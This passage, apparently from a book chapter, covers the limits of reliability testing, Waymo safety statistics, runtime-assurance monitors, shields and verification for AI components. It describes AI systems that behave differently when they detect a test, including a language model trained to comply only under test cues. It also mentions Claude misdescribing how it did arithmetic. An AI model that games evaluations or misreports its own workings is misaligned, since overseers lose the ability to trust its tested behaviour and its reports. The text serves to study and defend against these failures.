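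Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test records from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later repairs improve reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule this out by testing is to run the repaired program for a long time again.

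### What a failure-free past says about the future

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how likely a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing is to run for another *t* hours. If it fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance is e^(−λ*t*). The tester doesn't know λ, so they average this chance over all its possible values. A tester who starts with no preference among the values should now give each one a weight proportional to e^(−λ*t*₀), because that is how probable the failure-free period would be at that rate. The average is

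∫ e^(−λ*t*) · *t*₀ e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), with λ running from 0 to infinity.

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability of surviving without a failure is one half. A system that has worked perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of working for the next 1,000. Its chance of surviving falls to 95% after only about 53 hours. To conclude that a system has an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, the tester must first see it run for 10⁹ hours without a failure.

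A tester who already has good reason to expect a low failure rate can do better, but Littlewood and Strigini show that nearly all the confidence must then come from that reason rather than from the tests. To conclude that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing, the tester essentially has to believe this before testing starts.

Such a belief might come from the maker's earlier products. If a company has used one method for *n* products and all of them were extremely reliable, a similar calculation gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one will be too. After eight such products, this is 90%, which is far from enough. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

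Some complex products are extremely reliable, but people learn this only after many copies have been in use for years. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show how much testing it can take to demonstrate reliability. In 2016 they had not driven far enough to show whether they were safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance needed in *Driving to Safety*. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. If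 the fleet's death rate matched the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

Waymo, the largest operator, has since driven that far with no one at the wheel. The company reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, calculated from the company's published rates and percentages.

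| Kind of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Even three crashes are enough to support a strong conclusion. A fleet that averaged 7.8 serious crashes over this distance would have three or fewer only 5% of the time. So even allowing for luck, the reduction is probably at least 87%, if the comparison with human drivers is fair.

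Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.9 over that distance, so a fleet just as dangerous as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

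The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two weaknesses in the institute's comparison. The cars did not use freeways during the study, and they often drove empty, so there were fewer people in them to hurt. Waymo's figures also exclude freeways. About the empty cars, Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes. This leaves little doubt that the cars injure fewer people per mile on the streets where they operate.

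At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that driverless cars have a lower death rate. One death would raise the distance required to about 435 million miles, regardless of who was at fault. At least one has occurred. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. The large reduction in serious crashes suggests that deaths are lower too, but this assumes that a driverless car's serious crashes are about as likely to be fatal as a human driver's, which there is not yet enough mileage to confirm.

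Engineers could assess rare events sooner by estimating their probability from the system's internal structure, but existing methods for neural networks work mainly on untrained networks.

### What the calculations assume

The rule of three applies only if future use resembles the tests. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where use differed from the earlier record. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record on a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence for using it on the 737 MAX. But the subsystem worked differently in important ways on the new aircraft. Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

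An explanation helps people judge which differences matter. The thermostat's algebra includes the outside temperature but not the colour of the walls, so its owner can repaint the room without testing it again. Nobody has a comparable list of what matters for a trained network. Engineers who build physical structures can also allow a margin, because a bridge that has carried 40 tonnes will almost certainly carry 20. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, because an unusual combination of ordinary events can make it fail.

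Failures must also be independent. Ten thousand cars that drive for an hour each do not provide 10,000 hours of varied experience if they all drive on the same sunny afternoon. Because they run the same software, one event can also affect all of them. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars came to a halt at once.

The same problem arises when engineers hope that separately written programs will not fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together only about three times in 10¹⁰ hours. But suppose some difficult inputs make more than one program fail, and joint failures actually happen once in 10⁷ hours. A 100-year test would probably reveal none of them, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate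 the rate of joint failures by a factor of more than 300. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Another assumption is that the system stays the same. Strigini made this point about Kalra and Paddock's calculation in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. The company combines their mileage because each version alone has driven too little for a useful comparison, and it uses other methods to approve each new release. If engineers can explain a system, they may be able to show that a change affects only one part of it and keep most of the old evidence. Retraining a neural network may change any of its weights, so strictly speaking the count of trials starts again from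 zero.

The calculations also do not apply if somebody is looking for failures. If a program fails on one input in a million, an attacker who can try a thousand inputs a second on a copy of it will find a failure in about 17 minutes on average.

### Systems that behave differently in tests

Finally, the system must not behave differently because it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which repeating the laboratory test would not have shown.

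Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this problem mathematically for AI systems. A tester observes how a system responds in a finite set of situations. The system may also receive some signal *z* that is more common in tests than in ordinary use, such as a particular style of question. Let π(*a* | *h*, *z*) be the probability that the system takes action *a* given earlier events *h* and signal *z*. Suppose two systems have the same π for every situation and signal that can occur in the tests, but behave differently elsewhere. The probability of any test record is a product of the tester's probabilities and the system's, averaged over *z*. These are the same for both systems, so each possible record is as probable for one system as for the other. No analysis of the records can therefore distinguish the two systems better than guessing.

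The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions, since it starts with two systems that behave identically in the tests. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result, not a proof that testing is useless. Its practical importance depends on whether such pairs occur. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the layouts in actual use do. Three different robots all stay safe in the tests. One always avoids the lava, another relies on the guardrails and fails without them, and the third takes the safe route when it detects many guardrails but otherwise takes a shortcut through the lava.

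A tester who thought of removing some guardrails would soon find the two dangerous robots, but it is hard to know what to remove. Volkswagen's engineers chose their signal deliberately, but training might make a system depend on any feature that all its tests share, as Thompson's circuit depended on the temperature of the laboratory. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt explicitly indicated a test. The model behaved differently when the prompt indicated a test less directly, so ordinary training is enough to produce a system whose behaviour depends on such a feature.

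Testers can limit the problem by making tests hard to recognise. Let *I* be the information that the signal carries about whether the system is in a test or in use, assuming both are equally likely. Santos-Grueiro proves that the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2*I*). If the signal carries no information, the system must behave the same way in both. But the limit is weak when failures are rare. With *I* = 0.005, a very faint signal, the probabilities can still differ by up to 10 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most one in a thousand, testers would have to reduce *I* to 0.0000005, and they have no obvious way to confirm that they have succeeded.

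Driverless cars largely avoid this difficulty because their evidence comes from real journeys. Santos-Grueiro concludes that if a system has to be safe before anyone uses it, testers also need some evidence from inside the system.

### Whether a good record is enough for trust

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem with computer simulations, which scientists rely on without being able to check every step. In 2009 Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that matters to its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if human limitations prevent the person from ever knowing them all. By this definition, a billion-step simulation of a thermostat is essentially opaque, even though a few lines of algebra explain what the thermostat does. Large neural networks are also opaque in Humphreys's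 sense, but so far they have no such explanation.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can be justified in trusting an opaque process. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. Durán and Formanek list four grounds for considering a simulation reliable: its developers have checked the program and compared its results with measurements, its results change little when its assumptions change, similar simulations have a history of success, and experts have contributed their knowledge to it.

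The argument is persuasive for moderate reliability. If a program has read 3,000 X-rays correctly under realistic conditions, a hospital has good evidence about its error rate, and a theory of how the program works might not add much. But some of Durán and Formanek's grounds are weaker for neural networks. The scientists who write a climate simulation choose its equations and can check that the program solves them. Nobody chose the rules that a trained network follows, so experts have less to check, and the case for relying on the network depends more on its record of success.

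Critics of reliabilism also ask which process has to be reliable. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised this "generality problem" in 1998. The same trip counts as a Waymo trip, a Waymo trip in Los Angeles, and a Waymo trip in Los Angeles in heavy rain, and the safety record may differ for each. According to Waymo, its cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Passengers would like the figure for trips like their own, but the more narrowly they define those trips, the fewer miles of data there are. With an explanation of how the car drives, they could determine which conditions affect its safety.

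A reliabilist can answer that explanations are fallible too. For example, Claude's explanation of how it had added two numbers described a method it had not used. A tested record may be a better basis for trust than a plausible explanation. This is a good reason not to accept untested explanations, but a correct explanation can reveal a danger that the record does not show.

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate. A simpler program, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the prediction to decide who could safely go home, they would have denied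 these patients the care that had lowered their risk. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern, along with others they could not see, and decided not to use it on patients.

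## Making a system safe around a component nobody can explain

The pneumonia researchers could not interpret their neural network, so they did not use it on patients. Engineers who want to use such a network can instead design the rest of the system so that the network's mistakes do no harm. The network is then an *unexplained component*, a system part whose behaviour nobody can currently explain. The whole system can still have a universal guarantee if the proof relies on something simpler, such as a backup controller or a program that checks answers. The proof also needs an accurate model, though usually not of the network.

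### A car with a backup controller

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe with a simpler backup. The backup performs badly, but it is simple enough for engineers to prove that it is safe. A monitor leaves the advanced controller in charge until the system is about to reach a state from which the backup could no longer rescue it, and then switches to the backup.

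Suppose a neural network is driving a car towards a wall, and the specification is that the car must never hit it. The backup controller does nothing but brake. The monitor checks the car's speed and distance from the wall every half second, and the brakes respond at once. Engineers know that the brakes take at least 5 metres per second off the speed every second, and that the engine can add at most 2. When the car is moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the monitor works as follows:

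1. It calculates the worst that could happen before the next check. At full acceleration, the car would travel 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second.
2. It calculates how much room the car would then need to stop. A car with speed *v* and braking rate *b* stops in *v*²/(2*b*) metres, which is 21²/10 = 44.1.
3. It adds the two distances, which gives 54.35 metres. If the wall is at least that far away, the network stays in charge for another half second. Otherwise, the backup controller brakes.

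For any speed *v*, engine acceleration *a* and time between checks *t*, the distance *d* to the wall must satisfy

*d* ≥ *vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*).

If the car passes a check, it will still have room to stop at the next check, whatever the network does in between. If it fails a check, the backup controller starts braking while there is still room. A car that has room to stop at the start therefore never hits the wall. This proof uses no facts about the network, so engineers can retrain the network or replace it with another controller without redoing the proof.

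The monitor has to act before anything goes wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. They therefore call a state safe only if the system can keep meeting its specification from there.

Switching between controllers can make the ride jerky. If the car is 54 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, it fails the check and brakes. Half a second later it is 44.6 metres away at 17.5 metres per second. The monitor now requires only 43.2 metres, so the network takes over again and may accelerate. Hobbs and colleagues describe another design, which changes the advanced controller's command as little as possible. At 52 metres and 20 metres per second, that design would reduce a command for full acceleration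 to about 0.9 metres per second every second.

The engineers must still model the car and its surroundings. If the road is wet and the brakes work only half as well as they assumed, the car can hit the wall at more than 50 km/h. They could assume wet-road braking all the time, but the monitor would require 98 metres instead of 54, and the car would slow down unnecessarily on dry days. The monitor also needs a correct distance. If a second neural network estimates it from camera images, the guarantee again depends on a component nobody can explain. The wall is stationary, but on a busy road the engineers would also need to assume limits on how other drivers might move, and stopping might not be safe.

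### Runtime assurance in aviation

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup controller has to fly it out of danger. In May 2016 a student pilot in an American F-16 fighter fainted during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system's designers needed a terrain map and a model of how quickly an F-16 can pull up, but they did not need a model of the pilot.

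Engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*. *GURU* (2026) cites its use in flight control and spacecraft, and extends it to teams of AI agents that do engineering work. The agents propose actions, fixed rules determine which ones are accepted, and validated conventional programs serve as the fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting a learned controller's authority rather than making the controller verifiable.

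Even the backup controller can be an unexplained component. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the advance proof about the backup with checks made while the system runs. In the car example, the backup would propose a complete plan that ends with the car at rest. The monitor would use its model of the car to check that the network's next command, followed by this plan, avoids the wall. If the check failed, the car would carry out the last plan that passed. Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks in this way to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16s, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The guarantee comes entirely from the checks and the model of the aircraft.

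Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance still requires some confidence in the main controller. Suppose the backup fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. If a poor controller needs the backup every hour, the system will fail about once in 10,000 hours. If a better controller needs it once in 10,000 hours, the system will fail about once in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, testers can support the two rates behind that last figure with about 30,000 backup activations without a failure and about 30,000 hours in which the controller never needs the backup. Testing the whole system directly would take 300 million failure-free hours.

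This calculation is valid only if the backup is no more likely to fail when the main controller fails than when it works. Ice on a road might cause errors in the network and weaken the brakes at the same time. *GURU* notes that identical copies of a program contain the same faults, so the established defence in nuclear power stations is a backup with a different design.

### Shields for controllers that learn

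A controller that learns by trial and error has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. Researchers can add a *shield*, which blocks unsafe actions during training and often afterwards. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues showed how to build a shield automatically from a finite model of the task.

Suppose a cleaning robot must never run out of power away from its charger, and each metre it travels uses 1% or 2% of its battery. The model includes only the robot's distance from the charger and its remaining charge. A program first marks every state in which the battery is empty and the robot is away from the charger. It then marks any state from which every available move could lead to a marked state or drain the battery on the way. It repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. The unmarked states are those where the charge, in per cent, is at least twice the distance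 in metres.

The shield blocks any move that might lead out of these states. If the robot is 10 metres away with 21% left, the shield stops it from moving a metre further away, because it would then have at most 20% and need 22%. It can move a metre closer, because it would then have at least 19% and need only 18%. The robot can still learn which of the permitted moves clean the floor fastest.

The model can leave out the dirt, the furniture and the robot's neural network, but it must include everything that affects the charge. If the battery ages and each metre starts to use 3% of the charge, the shield will permit journeys that the robot cannot finish. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of quantities in the model. Ten quantities with a hundred possible values each give 10²⁰ states, too many for a program to check one by one. A robot that trained with a shield may never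 have learnt to avoid the blocked moves, so removing the shield later could be dangerous.

### Checking the answer

When an unexplained component produces an answer instead of controlling a machine, people can often check the answer before they use it. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Understanding AI reported in November 2026. Levent Alpöge found it with the language model Claude, and nobody can fully explain how Claude works. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A small program at the core of Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized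 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, reports computer checks that also confirmed it, along with a later version of 76,000 lines.

The proof would be just as certain if Claude had produced it by chance. People only need to confirm that the core program is sound and that the statement it checked is the Riemann hypothesis. The statement and the definitions behind it are far shorter than the proof.

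This is possible only for tasks that have a precise specification of a correct answer and a way to check an answer in the time available.

| Task | Can people check the output before using it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Yes | A program can check each step |
| Find the factors of a large number | Yes | Multiplying them takes a moment |
| Plan a delivery round of under eight hours | Yes, if the driving times are right | A program can add up the times |
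| Find the shortest delivery round | Often not | Proving that no shorter round exists may take too long |
| Diagnose pneumonia from an X-ray | No | No formula defines what the disease looks like |
| Steer a car | Only with a model of the road | The result of a command depends on the surroundings |

A delivery plan that meets the time limit could still send a heavy van over a weak bridge. Such gaps in a check matter more when a program searches for outputs that pass it, because the search may find outputs that pass without doing what was intended. This happened when researchers tried to evolve an oscillator and got a radio receiver.

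The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that an AI tool may not need formal approval if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should need approval at a level that matches the risk.

### What it costs to use a component people can explain

Engineers can also avoid the problem by choosing a component that people understand. Sometimes this loses no accuracy. In 2015 Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original pneumonia project, and colleagues tried a more modern readable model on the same problem. It adds up a separate score for each fact about the patient, such as age or blood pressure, and for some pairs of facts. Doctors can look at a graph of each score. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model gave the patient who died a higher risk about 86% of the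 time. A random forest, a less readable method that combines many decision trees, did so about 85% of the time. The readable model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but doctors could see the mistake and remove it.

Other tasks are less favourable. The language models that OpenAI made easier to explain needed at least a hundred times as much computation as ordinary ones. Aviation has a similar problem with memory. ACAS X, a new family of collision-avoidance systems, tells pilots or drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation from a mathematical model of encounters and stored the results in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced version of the horizontal part exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a recent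 flight computer has half a gigabyte of memory.

A small neural network can reproduce most of the table, but a wrong answer could turn an aircraft towards the other one. Christensen and colleagues therefore combine the network with a list of its own mistakes, which they call a *Safety Net*:

1. Train the network on the table.
2. Run it on every entry and record each one it gets wrong, with the right answer.
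3. In flight, look for the situation in the list of mistakes first, and use the network only if it is not there.

The network and its list of exceptions together are guaranteed to give the same answer as the table for every entry, even though nobody can explain the network. A less accurate network only makes the list longer. In the best designs, the network matched at least 97% of entries. The combined system was nearly a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

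These were simplified versions of ACAS X. The horizontal one assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. The full systems cover up to 10,000 times as many situations. The method also checks only the points in the table, and a real encounter usually falls between them. An earlier version of the method used verification programs to cover whole regions, but considered only one pair of speeds and one point in time. Both versions guarantee that the system agrees with the table, but whether the table's advice is good depends on how well its designers modelled aircraft and pilots.

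### What aviation regulators ask of learned components

EASA's rules for AI are not yet final. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025, and the comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that in September the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also published a draft of its latest technical guidance, which extends to reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present.

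For ordinary flight software, engineers trace each part of the program back to a requirement. They cannot do this for the weights of a neural network, so EASA asks for *learning assurance*, which is evidence about how the network was developed and how it performs. EASA's 2026 summary lists questions an authority might ask an applicant, including what the system is for, what nobody should use it for, and whether the training data represent the conditions it will meet. Other questions cover whether it performs well on new data and under small disturbances, and how the operator will notice if its performance declines. The guidance also requires explanations suited to the people who use them, but not a complete account of how the network works.

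The applicant's main remaining modelling task is therefore to describe the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the component has to work. For a system that recognises runways, this might include the weather, the time of day and the angle of approach. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the June draft, EASA treats this description as a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. The agency accepts that nobody can verify everything a learned system might do, and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty within limits. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says developers have little guidance on how to write such a description. If they omit a condition that matters, neither the training data nor the tests have to include it.

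Monitors can detect some of these omissions in flight. EASA's guidance includes monitors that check whether the input is within the permitted conditions and whether it looks statistically normal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes another, which checks whether the network has internally represented the features it needs to make a prediction, so an operator would know which feature was missing. So far, nobody has formally specified which features should be present for a given task, or shown that they stay the same when engineers retrain the network.

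EASA also limits what learned components may do. It told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the first rules will keep them out of the most critical functions and will not let safety-related systems keep learning in service. The ban on learning in service keeps earlier test results relevant. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, said that EASA does not expect before 2035 to approve AI that acts on its own decisions, even if people can override it. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It considers any system unsuitable if people cannot understand its processing, which, if taken literally, would exclude today's large neural networks.

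### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee to much more capable systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose that every such system should come with three things:

- A *world model*, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification*, which states in terms of that model what must not happen.
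- A *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification, or at least proves a limit on the probability that it does not.

The AI system can remain unexplained. In the car example, the world model consists of the facts about the engine, brakes and wall; the specification is that the car never hits the wall; and the verifier is the proof about the monitor.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much assurance they provide. At level 0 there is no world model, only assumptions hidden in the training data. At level 1 the model is a trained simulator, which is itself an unexplained component. At level 3 experts have checked every part of the model, and at level 4 the model comes with a proof that it agrees with the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification must hold in every possible world. A rule that a car's computer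 must never apply the accelerator and brake together could meet this standard, because it concerns only the computer's output.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without estimating how likely each action is, and proving that the system is safe in every case. A car's designers might assume that a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. With such a cautious assumption, the car might hardly be able to move in a crowded street.

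The proof is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof covering *n* steps guarantees that the real system will meet the specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37% chance of success. Reaching 99% requires an ε of about one in 100,000. Engineers usually have to estimate ε from observations, so part of the universal guarantee becomes statistical.

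Critics argue that nobody can specify the physical world well enough for formal verification. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a verifier to use, and even if they did, nobody could measure the present state of the world accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about what will happen next. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, argues that proving a new molecule harmless would require an enormous advance in microbiology, because scientists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

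Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but avoids overstating it. Second, if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. Third, every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, so it is better to state them.

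The first and third replies are sound, but they do not show that the guarantee will be strong enough to be useful. The second is weaker, because an AI system could cause a disaster with a model that is accurate about only one plan, while a proof of safety needs a model that covers every plan. The critics' argument is therefore strong against broad specifications, such as "never harm anyone's health", but less so against narrow ones about things people have designed, such as chips and programs.

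The main programme in this field has moved in that direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. ARIA (2025) invited proposals for machine-learning research towards showing how to build a "gatekeeper" that uses world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI systems. But in November 2025 Dalrymple, who led the programme, told ARIA that a dedicated machine-learning team had become less valuable because general AI models had improved faster than expected. ARIA dropped that part of the plan.

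In 2026 the programme changed leadership but kept the aim of building mathematical tools for assuring AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Its second programme thesis describes open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce designs and programs that come with proofs. Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified software, but does not think it can replace other work on AI safety. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that progress in automated theorem proving could make the necessary proofs substantially easier to find, and the Riemann proof is evidence of such progress. Writing the right specification and an accurate world model may remain as hard as before.

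### Safety as a property of the whole arrangement

Even correct proofs about every component may not make a system safe. Kroll and colleagues argue that safety is a property of the whole system of machines, people and organisations, because accidents can happen when every part works as intended. They describe a program that American health services used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost, and its makers used this as a measure of how ill the patient was. But less money was spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. A monitor that compared the predicted costs with the real ones would not have revealed the problem.

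Failures caused by interactions the designers overlooked may become more common in systems that combine many connected computers and machines. Ledinot (2021), in *CPS Engineering*, writes that such interactions are now about as worrying as broken components. Ledinot recommends treating safety mainly as a question of control, meaning whether the whole system can stay within its limits despite disturbances, including broken parts.

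Safety mechanisms interact with the rest of the system and can cause accidents themselves. The subsystem behind the Boeing 737 MAX accidents automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In both accidents, which killed 346 people in total, the sensor was wrong and the pilots struggled against a system that Boeing had not properly explained to them. A monitor that takes over from a neural network could cause a similar accident if it relied on a faulty sensor. Engineers therefore have to consider what happens when the backup acts unnecessarily, for instance when a car brakes hard with a lorry close behind it.

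EASA warns that putting a human supervisor "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little. A supervisor who has seen a network work perfectly for months may not be paying attention when it fails. Designers have to decide what the supervisor will see, how much time there will be to react, and who will keep the supervisor in practice.

Engineers cannot model all this with equations like those for the car. Kroll and colleagues say that attention to organisations and incentives can reduce risks but never eliminate them. They accept that engineers must test and check components, but think the best approach is to remove the hazard. For example, a drug pump that can never hold a lethal dose cannot give one from a single filling, whatever its controller does. Its designers need to know which doses are lethal, and nurses need to know how often they may refill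 it, but nobody needs to understand the controller.
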